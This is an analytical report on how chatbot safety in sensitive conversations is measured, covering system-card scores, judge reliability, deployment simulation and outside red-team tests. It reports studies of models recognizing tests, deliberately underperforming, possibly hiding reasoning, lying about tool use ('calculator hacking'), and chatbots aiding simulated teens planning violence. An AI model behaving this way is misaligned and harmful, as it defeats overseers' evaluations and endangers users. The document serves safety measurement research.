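The Opus 5 card, from July 2026, has newer results for suicide and self-harm. Anthropic ran the multi-turn test on each model alone and, where the model was available on Claude.ai, again with the system prompt used there. Neither run included the monitoring that Anthropic adds to the finished product. The ± figures are margins of error in percentage points.

| Model | Single messages, model alone | Multi-turn, model alone | Multi-turn, with Claude.ai prompt |
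|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 99.28% | 61% ± 10 | 85% ± 7 |
| Mythos 5 | 99.67% | 54% ± 14 | not offered |
| Fable 5 | 99.34% | 58% ± 14 | 96% ± 6 |
| Sonnet 5 | 98.80% | 63% ± 10 | 90% ± 6 |
| Opus 5 | 99.28% | 69% ± 9 | 90% ± 9 |

Mythos 5 had the best score on single messages and the worst on conversations. Its last place could be due to chance, because the test was small. A 14-point margin of error implies only about 50 conversations, if the margins are 95% intervals. Opus 5's 8-point lead over Opus 4.8 is also within the margins of error.

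A conversation passes only if the model behaves appropriately throughout, but this rule alone can't easily explain the low multi-turn scores. If 99.28% of Opus 5's replies were appropriate and failures were independent, the chance of passing would fall to 69% only after about 51 replies. More likely, the multi-turn cases are harder, earlier turns affect the model's replies, or both.

The Claude.ai prompt raised every model's score by more than 20 points, which is more than the difference between the best and worst models without it. A score therefore means little without knowing which instructions the model had. Anthropic had also revised the prompt before release to correct faults it found in Opus 5's replies. If it measured the improvement on the same conversations that revealed those faults, the gain would probably be smaller on new ones. Anthropic had also addressed a decline in how well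 Mythos 5 and Fable 5 discussed suicide and self-harm, largely by updating the prompt.

Without a system prompt, Opus 4.5 scored 86% in December and Opus 5 scored 69% in July. Anthropic kept changing the tests, so the lower score doesn't show that Claude got worse. According to *Section 8*, a summary of the appendix to an earlier 2026 card, Anthropic had begun testing disordered eating separately from suicide and self-harm. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic replaced its multi-turn test of influence operations with a broader one. Comparisons within a card are more reliable, because Anthropic reports older models' results alongside the new one's. But even within a card, Anthropic advises against comparing scores for different kinds of harm, since each has its own scoring guide.

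Anthropic's policy experts also read the transcripts and found differences that a pass rate would not show. Opus 5 tended to write long, roundabout replies that could overwhelm someone who was struggling. It sometimes agreed with people's fears about seeking help, and it speculated about diagnoses more often than Opus 4.8. But it was less likely to promise that it would always be available. Anthropic considers this an improvement because the promise is untrue and may discourage people from seeking help elsewhere.

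Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) describes the model's mental health and child safety results as comparable to Opus 5's. In multi-turn tests of misuse, Opus 5.5 did better in conversations about biological weapons and worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. It still had the best score of any model so far on Anthropic's automated audit, so an overall score can improve while safety in particular kinds of conversation gets worse.

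### How scoring rules change the result

Suppose a judge rates the harm in each reply from 0 to 10 and gives a ten-reply conversation these scores:

0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 9, 1, 1

The replies in one conversation have an average harm score of 2, but the worst reply scores 9. In another conversation, all ten replies score 3. Which conversation is worse depends on whether they are compared by average score or by most harmful reply.

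The better rule depends on the kind of harm. Someone who wants dangerous instructions needs only one reply that provides them, so the worst reply matters most. For the novelist, a little flattery in all ten replies may do more damage than one gushing reply and nine honest ones, which the average would reflect better. Anthropic's requirement that a model behave appropriately throughout is a worst-reply rule, because one inappropriate reply fails the whole conversation. OpenAI's figure of over 95% for long conversations can't safely be compared with Anthropic's percentages, because OpenAI doesn't say whether it counts replies or conversations.

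Neither rule works if the judge scores each reply separately and the harm comes from the replies combined, as it did with the homework tutor's hints. Each hint might score 2 or 3, and only a judge that reads the entire conversation can give that conversation a 9.

The result also depends on when the test stops. If the conversation above had ended after seven replies, its average would have been 1.3 and its worst score 3, and it would probably have passed under either rule. If the test had stopped at the first reply above 5, the average would have been 2.25, because the mild replies at the end wouldn't have counted. Stopping at the first failure saves money, but the tester doesn't find out whether the model would have recovered.

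Results also depend on how many attempts the tester gets and how successes are counted. Suppose a tester makes ten attempts at each of 100 harmful goals and succeeds 20 times. The attack success rate is 2% per attempt, but the share of goals achieved at least once could be anywhere from 2%, if all the successes involved the same two goals, to 20%, if each involved a different goal.

Anthropic's security tests use an automated attacker that can make 400 calls to the model, learns when a safeguard has blocked it, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation. A low success rate for this attacker is much better evidence that the model resists attacks than the same rate from a single attempt per goal.

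### Who decides what is safe

The clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with one another 71–77% of the time, but some of that agreement would have happened by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction for this, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. At 74% agreement, the middle of OpenAI's range, κ depends on how often the clinicians called replies undesirable. If they called half of all replies undesirable, two people rating at random in those proportions would agree 50% of the time, and κ would be 0.48. If they called only a fifth undesirable, chance agreement would be 68% and κ would be 0.19. OpenAI doesn't give the proportions, but describes the reliability as fair.

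The clinicians also found smaller improvements than OpenAI's automated tests did. They judged that the updated GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o in difficult mental health conversations, and 42% fewer where users showed signs of emotional reliance. On the automated tests, the failure rate fell by about 89% for mental health and 94% for emotional reliance. The choice of judge can't fully explain the gap, because the automated tests used a different baseline, an earlier GPT-5. But in Meta's *MART* experiment, human raters also found a smaller improvement than the automatic scorer did.

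Judge models can come close to a consensus of clinicians when both follow the same detailed scoring guide. They do less well when the categories are hard to define, as did the model that labelled Moore and colleagues' logs. A judge can also give the same wrong label every time, and running it again won't reveal the mistake.

A judge may make errors by reacting to the style of a reply. Liu, Zheng and colleagues tried to rule this out in *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*. Each of nine simulated users had three 12-turn conversations with a chatbot. In one, the researchers intervened periodically to bring the chatbot back to the facts. In another, they gave it a safety-minded persona once, and in the third they did not intervene. Two GPT-5 models then scored how far the chatbot had endorsed unsupported beliefs, on a scale from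 −1 to 4.

The periodic intervention lowered the average score by 0.55 points compared with no intervention, and the single instruction worked about as well. Liu and colleagues removed the instructions from the transcripts so the judges couldn't tell which version they were scoring. But a statistical test could still identify the version from the chatbot's wording 55.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% by guessing. The judges may therefore have been rewarding a cautious tone as well as, or instead of, better answers.

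Shared training may also hide failures. In Anthropic's multi-turn tests, one Claude model plays the user and another responds. If both have learned the same mistaken idea of what a distressed person needs, the simulated user may react well to a bad reply, and a judge with similar training may approve of it. Human checks are the main protection against this. More than 30 clinical experts helped Transluce define and validate the 14 behaviours it scores, and people labelled some conversations to check its judges.

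*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026) also uses simulated users and judge models. Its supplement lists the demographic and professional characteristics of the clinicians who took part in its validation study, which is useful because people from different backgrounds rate safety differently. Homan and colleagues found that combinations of ethnicity, gender and age affected how their raters labelled the same conversations, and that ethnicity and gender had a particularly strong combined effect among South Asian and East Asian women.

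The make-up of a panel can therefore reverse a label. Suppose 70% of one group and 40% of another would call a reply unsafe. On a panel drawn equally from both, 55% would call it unsafe. If four-fifths of the panel came from the second group, only 46% would, and the majority label would be "safe". A judge model trained on majority labels learns answers that depend on who was on the panel.

### Models that recognize a test

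Even a well-scored test is misleading if the model behaves differently because it has recognized the test. If a is the share of test conversations that the model recognizes, its measured safe-response rate is

m = a × s₁ + (1 − a) × s₂

where s₁ is the rate when it recognizes the test and s₂ is the rate when it doesn't. The second rate matters more for real users. Suppose a model scores 90% and is always safe when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes a fifth of the conversations, its rate in the rest is 87.5%. If it recognizes four-fifths, its rate in the rest is only 50%.

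Nobody knows for certain how often a model recognizes that it is being tested, but the rate can rise without anyone intending it. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI examined its o3 model's written reasoning on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The share of these tests in which o3 wrote that it was probably in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% during a stage of training meant to improve its abilities, before any safety training. This mattered because OpenAI had already found that such recognition changed how often o3 misbehaved.

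A model's written reasoning may also not show everything it is aware of. In a scenario where o3 could falsify records, the share of runs in which it reasoned about oversight or rewards fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between the end of that training stage and release, while misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether o3 had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had only stopped writing the other reasons down. Claude Opus 4.6 less often mentioned being tested than its predecessor, but further analysis in Anthropic's system card suggested that it could often tell tests from real use without saying so.

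Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model look safer, because the model can misjudge what the testers want, for example by assuming that they will reward it for following every instruction. OpenAI also tested o3 on questions after letting it learn that a high score would have unwelcome consequences, such as blocking its release. Between the end of the same training stage and release, the share of runs with reasoning about oversight or rewards rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and the share with deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

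These scenarios mostly involved tasks such as coding and record-keeping, so they don't show how much awareness of being tested affects tests with a distressed user. Long conversations could make the problem worse, because each message gives the model another chance to detect something artificial, such as a user who writes flawlessly and never changes the subject. If the model then responded more cautiously, its replies would seem to get safer as the conversation went on, which could hide a real decline in safety.

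Real conversations should be harder to recognize as tests because they contain people's misspellings and digressions, although a model may notice that the earlier replies don't read like its own. OpenAI found reasoning about oversight or rewards in about 0.03% of ChatGPT's replies in a sample of production traffic, which suggests that ordinary users seldom prompt such reasoning. Improving the judge doesn't correct for evaluation awareness, because a model that behaves well only in tests can produce the same test transcripts as one that behaves well everywhere.

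## Whether gains on tests carry over to real use

A higher test score can support three different predictions about a product. The weakest is that the model will also fail less often with users. A stronger prediction is that failures in use will fall by the same proportion as failures on the test, so if one halves, the other will too. The strongest is a specific failure rate in use, such as five rule-breaking replies in every 100,000. A test that correctly predicts fewer failures can still be useless for estimating that rate.

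Only the rate shows how many bad replies people will get. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) gives the expected number as

E[failures] = Q × p

where Q is the number of queries and p is the chance that a reply fails. Two models that pass 99.9% and 99.99% of a test look almost the same in a table, but over a billion replies that is a million failures against 100,000. The definition of failure matters too. With 9,000 responses from each model to the same 90 prompts, the ratio between models' failure rates changed when the definition widened to include such things as gibberish. And the formula is only as good as p, which a test measures on its own prompts and not on the ones users send.

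### OpenAI's October 2025 figures

In October 2025, OpenAI retrained ChatGPT's default model on sensitive conversations and published its test gains alongside estimates of how far bad replies had fallen in production traffic. The tests compared the new GPT-5 with the August version on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each of three areas. The table gives the fall in test failures as 1 − (1 − new score)/(1 − old score).

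| Area | Old score | New score | Fall in test failures | Estimated fall in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% | 92% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 94% | about 80% |

Failures fell both on the test and in real use in all three areas, but by a similar amount only for self-harm. In conversations about psychosis or mania, they fell by 89% on the test and 65% in real use, leaving 11% and 35% of the old failures. For emotional reliance, 6% remained on the test and an estimated 20% or so in real use. In both areas, the share remaining was roughly three times as large in real use as on the test.

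These comparisons are not exactly like-for-like because OpenAI built the tests around its earlier models' failures. A replacement model can therefore score much better on them without failing users any less often.

The close match between the self-harm figures, a 61% fall on the test and a 65% fall in real use, may be a coincidence. The test scored only the new model, while OpenAI attributes the fall in real use partly to additional safeguards. Failures also fell by less on the two self-harm tests in OpenAI's system card addendum, by 47% where users expressed an intention to harm themselves and by 44% where they asked for instructions.

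OpenAI's real-use estimate for mental health covers challenging conversations in production traffic, while its estimate for emotional reliance covers ChatGPT's replies more broadly. OpenAI gives no starting rate or margin of error for any of its three estimates. It warns that error rates on the tests don't represent average traffic, so the 8% of test conversations that the new model still got wrong doesn't predict its error rate in real use.

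### When tests and live use disagree

A model can score worse than its predecessor on a test and still do better in real use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports hard tests of both models, of which Thinking spends longer reasoning before it answers. It also reports early results from A/B tests, in which some users get the new model and others the old one. On emotional reliance, GPT-5.1 Thinking scored slightly worse than its predecessor on the hard test (78.5% against 81.2%) but did better with real users, and OpenAI had high statistical confidence in that improvement. On mental health, GPT-5.1 Instant's test score fell from 94.4% to 88.3%, so it failed about twice as often, but the A/B test showed a slight improvement, with low confidence.

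OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports a similar mismatch between tests and real use for self-harm. The safe-response rate fell from 92.3% for GPT-5.2 Instant to 89.5% for GPT-5.3 Instant on fixed conversations, and from 92.0% to 91.1% with simulated users. But OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies in live experiments and promised to investigate the disparity.

An experiment can easily miss an increase in bad replies when they are this rare. If the old model gives five bad replies per 100,000, and the experiment collects 100,000 replies from each model, a new model that fails 40% more often should give about seven, and a difference that small often arises by chance.

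Both results could also be right. OpenAI describes its hard tests as close to a worst case, because they are typically very long conversations in which earlier models have already behaved badly. Suppose one real conversation in 1,000 is like this, and the current model fails in 5% of these and 0.01% of the rest. A new model halves the failure rate in ordinary conversations but raises it to 7.5% in the troubled ones. The overall failure rate falls by about a sixth, so the A/B test would show an improvement, while the hard test would show that people in the worst conversations are at greater risk.

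Whether results on production traffic or on hard tests matter more depends on the harm. The commentator thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, welcomes more attention to production traffic and doesn't much mind if a determined user can extract hateful statements, as long as they are rare in practice. That is reasonable for hateful statements, but a low rate of harm in average traffic would have done little to help Allan Brooks, whose three weeks with ChatGPT were far from average and close to what the hard tests contain.

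### Replaying conversations with an unreleased model

Deployment simulation tries to estimate the rate directly, by testing a new model on the conversations that people have been having with the old one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

1. The researchers take a random sample of users' messages from recent traffic. They keep each conversation up to the sampled message and delete everything after it.
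2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Judge models with fixed instructions label each reply, and the share they label bad becomes the forecast.
5. After release, the same judges label real replies from the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

Because the sample consists of messages, someone who sends 500 messages a day influences the forecast far more than someone who sends one. Long conversations also get more weight than they would in a sample of conversations.

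The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern disallowed content, including unsafe replies about self-harm, replies that reinforce delusions and replies that encourage emotional reliance. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a search.

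Williams and colleagues made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in hindsight. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts in March 2026, then improved the simulation after the model's release and registered new ones in April. The April forecasts were still blind, because nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes yet.

### How the forecasts did

The simulation did best at predicting whether the real rate would rise or fall. When the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases across three releases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's hard tests. For GPT-5.4 alone, the simulation was right in all four cases and the hard tests in two.

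Three of the hard tests' six misses concerned extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the test could not predict a change in either direction. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and the hard tests seven. Counting smaller changes too, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the hard tests in 16, but without extremism the simulation was right in 17 of 24 and the hard tests in 16. Replaying ordinary traffic clearly helps where every model passes the hard test, but where models still fail it, the hard test predicted the direction of change nearly as well. The comparison left out mental health and emotional reliance.

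Williams and colleagues measure the error in a forecast rate as the larger of forecast ÷ actual and actual ÷ forecast. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, forecasts of 15 and 6.67 are both wrong by a factor of 1.5. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of that size across all the forecasts, although the worst errors were around tenfold or more. The forecasts also correlated strongly with the actual rates (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). Some of that agreement was easy to get because some behaviors are always far more common than others, as invented facts are compared with praise for extremists.

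A more demanding comparison is with the assumption that GPT-5.4 would fail exactly as often as GPT-5.2. The team scored each prediction by

L(p) = −[r × log p + (1 − r) × log(1 − p)]

where p is the predicted rate and r is the share of real replies that the judges labelled bad. A lower score is better, and the formula penalizes a forecast heavily if it treats a common failure as very rare. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse than that of assuming no change. The hypothesis that it would win therefore got no support. The table shows eight of the categories, with rates per 100,000 replies.

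| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual | Better prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | No change |
| Mental health | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 | No change |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 | No change |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | Simulation |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | Simulation |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | Simulation |
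| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | No change |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | No change |

In all three categories that concern vulnerable users, the simulation's forecast was less accurate than assuming no change. The most troubling error was on emotional reliance, where the simulation predicted slightly fewer bad replies than before, but users got about two and a half times as many.

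The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast was 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how much anyone can rely on the current method.

The average score is a poor guide to rare harms, because common failures dominate it. Fabricated facts contributed about 700 times as much to the difference as self-harm did, and without that category the simulation would have had the better average. A transcription error in the old rate for fabricated facts had at first made the simulation look better. The team found and corrected the error after seeing the outcomes.

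The simulation was more accurate than the no-change assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Any forecast with some noise in it will tend to be less accurate than assuming no change when little changes. But nobody knows before a release which rates will change substantially. The figure of 12 out of 13 has the same weakness, since it also covers only cases where the change turned out to be large.

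### Where the errors come from

To separate the causes, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on its own traffic. The model and the users are the same, so any difference from the actual rates must come from the simulation, for instance because a search tool responds differently. They then compared this run with GPT-5.4's run on GPT-5.2's traffic, which isolates the effect of using older conversations.

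Most of the largest errors came from the simulated environment. If the simulation had matched the real environment perfectly, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. That is encouraging for OpenAI, because engineers can improve a simulation but can't stop people from changing what they talk about.

But more realism doesn't improve every forecast. A pilot forecast in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimated that about 47 in 100,000 replies would break the harassment policy. OpenAI expected the true figure to be lower because the pilot left out the product's other safeguards. The improved simulation predicted 36.5, but the measured rate was 63.4, so the pilot was closer.

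By June 2026, the simulation reproduced known traffic well. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports a median error of 1.2-fold when GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations. This check tests how closely the simulation reproduces the environment, not how well it forecasts a new model's behavior. OpenAI had published a forecast for GPT-5.5, but later changed the simulation too much to compare that forecast fairly with the outcome.

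OpenAI predicted that its flagship GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about as many violations overall as GPT-5.5, but roughly 40% fewer bad replies about mental health and 40% more disallowed sexual content. It called a change significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, and it did not correct for testing many categories. If ten categories were tested and none had really changed, one would be expected to look significant by chance.

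### What the simulation leaves out

The simulation tests a single reply from the new model, placed after a month of the old model's replies, so it can't show how the new model would have changed the conversations over that month. For example, if the new model is a little more flattering than the old one, the novelist who returns every evening will hear more praise, write different messages and perhaps come back more often. The simulation's judges also label only the last reply, so they would pass each of the homework tutor's hints individually.

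In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts. Without published figures, it is hard to know why. Later turns may have little effect on these rates, or the simulated users may not have continued the conversation realistically. The rates count bad replies, so even a perfect simulation of a month's conversation would add little if the harm came from a long series of individually acceptable replies.

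OpenAI sampled only ChatGPT traffic from people who let it use their data to improve its models, and it excluded temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. Someone who wants to talk about suicide without leaving a record has good reason to use a temporary chat. The study also covers only Thinking models, but when OpenAI ran its safety tests on new versions of GPT-5.6 in August 2026, it used their lowest reasoning settings because the vast majority of usage is at those settings.

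OpenAI also uses its own models as judges. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 20,000, it adds five per 100,000 to the measured rate, which equals the entire measured rate for self-harm under GPT-5.2. Such mistakes affect both the forecast and the later measurement, so the two can agree closely even if both are wrong.

There is also no single true failure rate to forecast, because in the typical category the rate varied more from week to week under one model than it changed from one model to the next. Updates to ChatGPT's instructions may explain part of this variation. Whatever the cause, some of the fall in bad replies that OpenAI estimated in October 2025 may have been unrelated to the new model.

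OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If each of ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users sent one message a week, a failure at that rate would still happen about 4,500 times a week. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Red-teaming is better suited to finding such rare failures.

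The audit for unknown failures has had one success so far, in hindsight. It would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model where the behaviour first appeared. The behaviour was fairly common in that model, and the audit might have missed a subtler failure.

### Whether a model can recognize the simulation

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 by giving complete conversations to a separate copy of the model and asking whether each was a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test and for any mention of oversight or grading.

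| Measure | Real traffic | Simulated traffic | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy says it is a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning says it is an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Reasoning considers oversight or grading | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

By these measures, simulated traffic closely resembles real traffic. The real conversations that the separate copy misclassified as tests mostly came from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments.

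The contrast with other tests is less informative about conversational safety. Those tests consisted of programming tasks, exam questions and scenarios that tempt a model to deceive or cheat, and the separate copy mostly recognized them by their format. None was a conversation with a simulated user in distress, so we can't assume the figure of nearly 100% applies to the multi-turn tests that Anthropic and OpenAI use for suicide and self-harm. Evaluation awareness also probably doesn't explain the simulation's lead over OpenAI's hard tests, because those tests come from real conversations as well.

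The comparison also left out one possible clue, the switch between models. In a real forecast, the unreleased model continues conversations that an older model began, but here GPT-5.2 continued its own.

### What outsiders can learn from public conversations

Only OpenAI can replay its own traffic, so *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) instead uses WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. WildChat's users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to the release of their transcripts. Sheahan and Carroll had five newer OpenAI models write a new final reply in about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the failure rates with OpenAI's estimates from production.

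The rates forecast from WildChat were off by a factor of about three on average, and 95% were within a factor of 11. This is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years out of date, but with a threefold error, a forecast of 10 in 100,000 could mean a true rate anywhere from about 3 to 30. Most changes between successive GPT-5 models were smaller than threefold. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better in a category, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

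WildChat provides little evidence about long conversations. About 67% of the sample had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. People also knew their transcripts would become public, which probably kept out many of the most sensitive conversations.

Outsiders are also at a disadvantage because they usually can't read a model's reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid this reasoning from the judge, the average error across the dishonesty categories rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. But the error for concealed uncertainty, where a model presents something doubtful as certain, grew about threefold, presumably because the doubt often appears only in the reasoning.

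Prediction errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories of failure closest to agents' longer, multi-step tasks as in the other categories. WildChat contains almost no such tasks. Using private data doesn't solve the problem, because a replay has to recreate the files, websites and programs that the agent was using. Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate these for about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's staff. At first, a judge that had to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. When the simulating model had access to the original session, the code and past tool responses, among other things, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

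OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) acknowledged in July that limited internal use of a new model had revealed unwanted behaviour that existing evaluations missed. OpenAI then built tests from those incidents and reports that doing better on them led to safer behaviour in use, but it gives no figures for the test results or the behaviour. By September it was also replaying coding work before a release. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks. Astra also did at least as well as Sol in every category of the card's hard tests, but the card warns that these tests don't show how often failures happen in ordinary traffic.

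In a separate run, Sheahan and Carroll also tested other companies' models, using 10,000 WildChat prompts and 15 models from four laboratories. GPT-5.4 Thinking judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned, without a list of categories. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for automated audits with simulated users. The WildChat and Petri rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 possible pairs of models.

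This agreement is surprising because one test uses brief everyday chats and the other uses long invented scenarios about serious misbehaviour. It may mean that ordinary conversations reveal something about how a model behaves when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest that the scores may agree because Petri's overall score largely reflects everyday faults, such as invented facts and badly judged refusals. Both sets of scores follow a similar trend over time, so general improvement between model generations could explain some of the agreement. The judge may also have favoured models trained to OpenAI's own standards, although the ranking hardly changed when OpenAI's older o3 model did the judging.

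## What outside tests find in released chatbots

Developers usually test a model with at least part of the finished product missing. An outsider can open an account and test what customers get, including the instructions, classifiers, memory, banners and alerts. But outsiders can't see how often failures happen among all users. A chatbot that fails on a quarter of a tester's prompts may fail more or less often in ordinary use, because the tester chose the prompts and only the company knows how many users write anything similar. Replaying public chats gives outsiders a rough estimate at best.

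### Four questions from a troubled teenager

CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit watchdog, tested the free default versions of ten popular chatbots between 5 November and 11 December 2025, according to SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* (2026).

The testers posed as two teenage boys, one in the United States and one in Ireland, and asked four questions in each conversation. According to Antena 3's *Investigație CNN*, a Romanian account of CNN's article, the conversation began with signs of a disturbed state of mind, moved on to past acts of violence, and ended with requests about particular targets and weapons. In the last two steps, eight of the ten chatbots gave guidance on getting weapons or finding real targets more than half the time.

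CCDH scored each reply on whether it helped the boy or refused, and on whether it discouraged him. According to a summary by the aggregator Briefly, a reply had to recognize the violent intent and warn of the safety, moral or legal consequences to count as discouragement. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that Perplexity helped in 100% of replies and Meta AI in 97%. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time, and only Claude consistently discouraged the boy, in 76% of replies.

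The result also depends on whether one counts replies or scenarios. The Indian Express' *From school maps to metal shrapnel* reports that Meta AI helped in 97% of its replies and in all 18 of the test's scenarios.

Some of the final questions would be ordinary without the earlier messages, since a politician's office address is public and hunters ask about rifles. The test therefore largely measures whether a chatbot applies what it learned two messages earlier, which many models also failed to do in *TAF-MED*'s medical conversations. Testers would have to ask the final questions alone to find out whether the earlier messages made the chatbots more or less willing to help.

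*‘Happy shooting!’* (2026), an AFP news agency report published by Malay Mail, includes replies from Meta and Google. Meta said it had taken immediate steps to fix the problem. Google said the testers had used an older model that no longer powers Gemini, and that its current model gave no "actionable" information beyond what a library or the open web offers.

Google's first point, about timing, is fair, since three months passed between the last test and publication. But its evidence about the newer model comes from an internal review, so outsiders would have to repeat the test to check it. On the second point, Google and CCDH apply different standards. Google asks how much the information adds to what anyone can find, while CCDH asks whether a chatbot should give it to this boy. His first three questions are reason enough to refuse him, even if he could find the information elsewhere.

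Four questions also cover very little of how a real case can develop. Antena 3 reports that a 16-year-old in Finland stabbed three pupils at his school in May 2025. According to court documents that CNN obtained, he had researched the attack on ChatGPT for almost four months and made hundreds of searches.

### Investigators with half a day

In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for the US Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Meyer (2026) reports in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* that investigators posing as ordinary users got help from all four. They needed less than half a day, according to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026). These results make it harder to believe CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, who called the risk "entirely preventable"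 and pointed to Claude as proof.

The two results for Claude are compatible. A boy who asks four questions and leaves puts far less pressure on a chatbot than an investigator with a whole morning to spend, and the companies may also have changed their models between December and May. A good score in the first kind of test is reassuring about how a chatbot responds to impulsive teenagers, but it is little evidence of how it would respond to a patient adult. Like other red-teaming, the government test does not measure how often a chatbot fails.

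Cisco reported in 2026 that no model it tested resisted every multi-turn attack. Cisco sells AI security products, so it has something to gain from this finding.

Other outside tests measure harm that develops more slowly. *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026) describes a benchmark from the Christchurch Call Foundation, which grew out of the response to the 2019 mosque attacks in New Zealand. The foundation tested 11 chatbots for the risk that they would radicalize a user who brings them a grievance.

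### One product before and after an update

Outsiders can check whether an announced improvement reaches users by giving a product the same prompts before and after the change. CCDH compared OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5 on prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse. GPT-5's responses contained harmful content 53% of the time, compared with 43% for GPT-4, according to slides from Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European Union programme.

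The most thorough test of this kind is *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) from Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that rates technology for families. In August 2026, OpenAI launched a teen version of ChatGPT, a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features for accounts it believes belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT on teen accounts just before the launch and ran the same prompts again afterwards.

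The set included 390 prompts about mental health. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of them called for a crisis resource, so nobody could adjust the standard to fit the replies. The table shows what the replies to those 201 prompts contained.

| The reply included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
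| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Any of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Advice to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent wording, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The fall from 77% to 74% amounts to about six prompts and could easily be chance. The fall in hotline referrals amounts to about twenty prompts, which is harder to attribute to chance. It also combines large changes in opposite directions. Replies about depression named a hotline 63% of the time before the launch and 3% after it, while for substance use the share rose from 4% to 58%. With more prompts about substance use and fewer about depression, the overall rate of hotline referrals would have gone up.

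For suicide and self-harm, the share of replies with a hotline fell from 88% to 77%, though the share with any resource stayed at 88%. Common Sense Media wants at least 95%. A year earlier, Common Sense Media (2025) had found that ChatGPT and three rivals were getting better at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm but consistently failed to recognize other mental health conditions. In 2026, ChatGPT was still strong and weak on much the same subjects.

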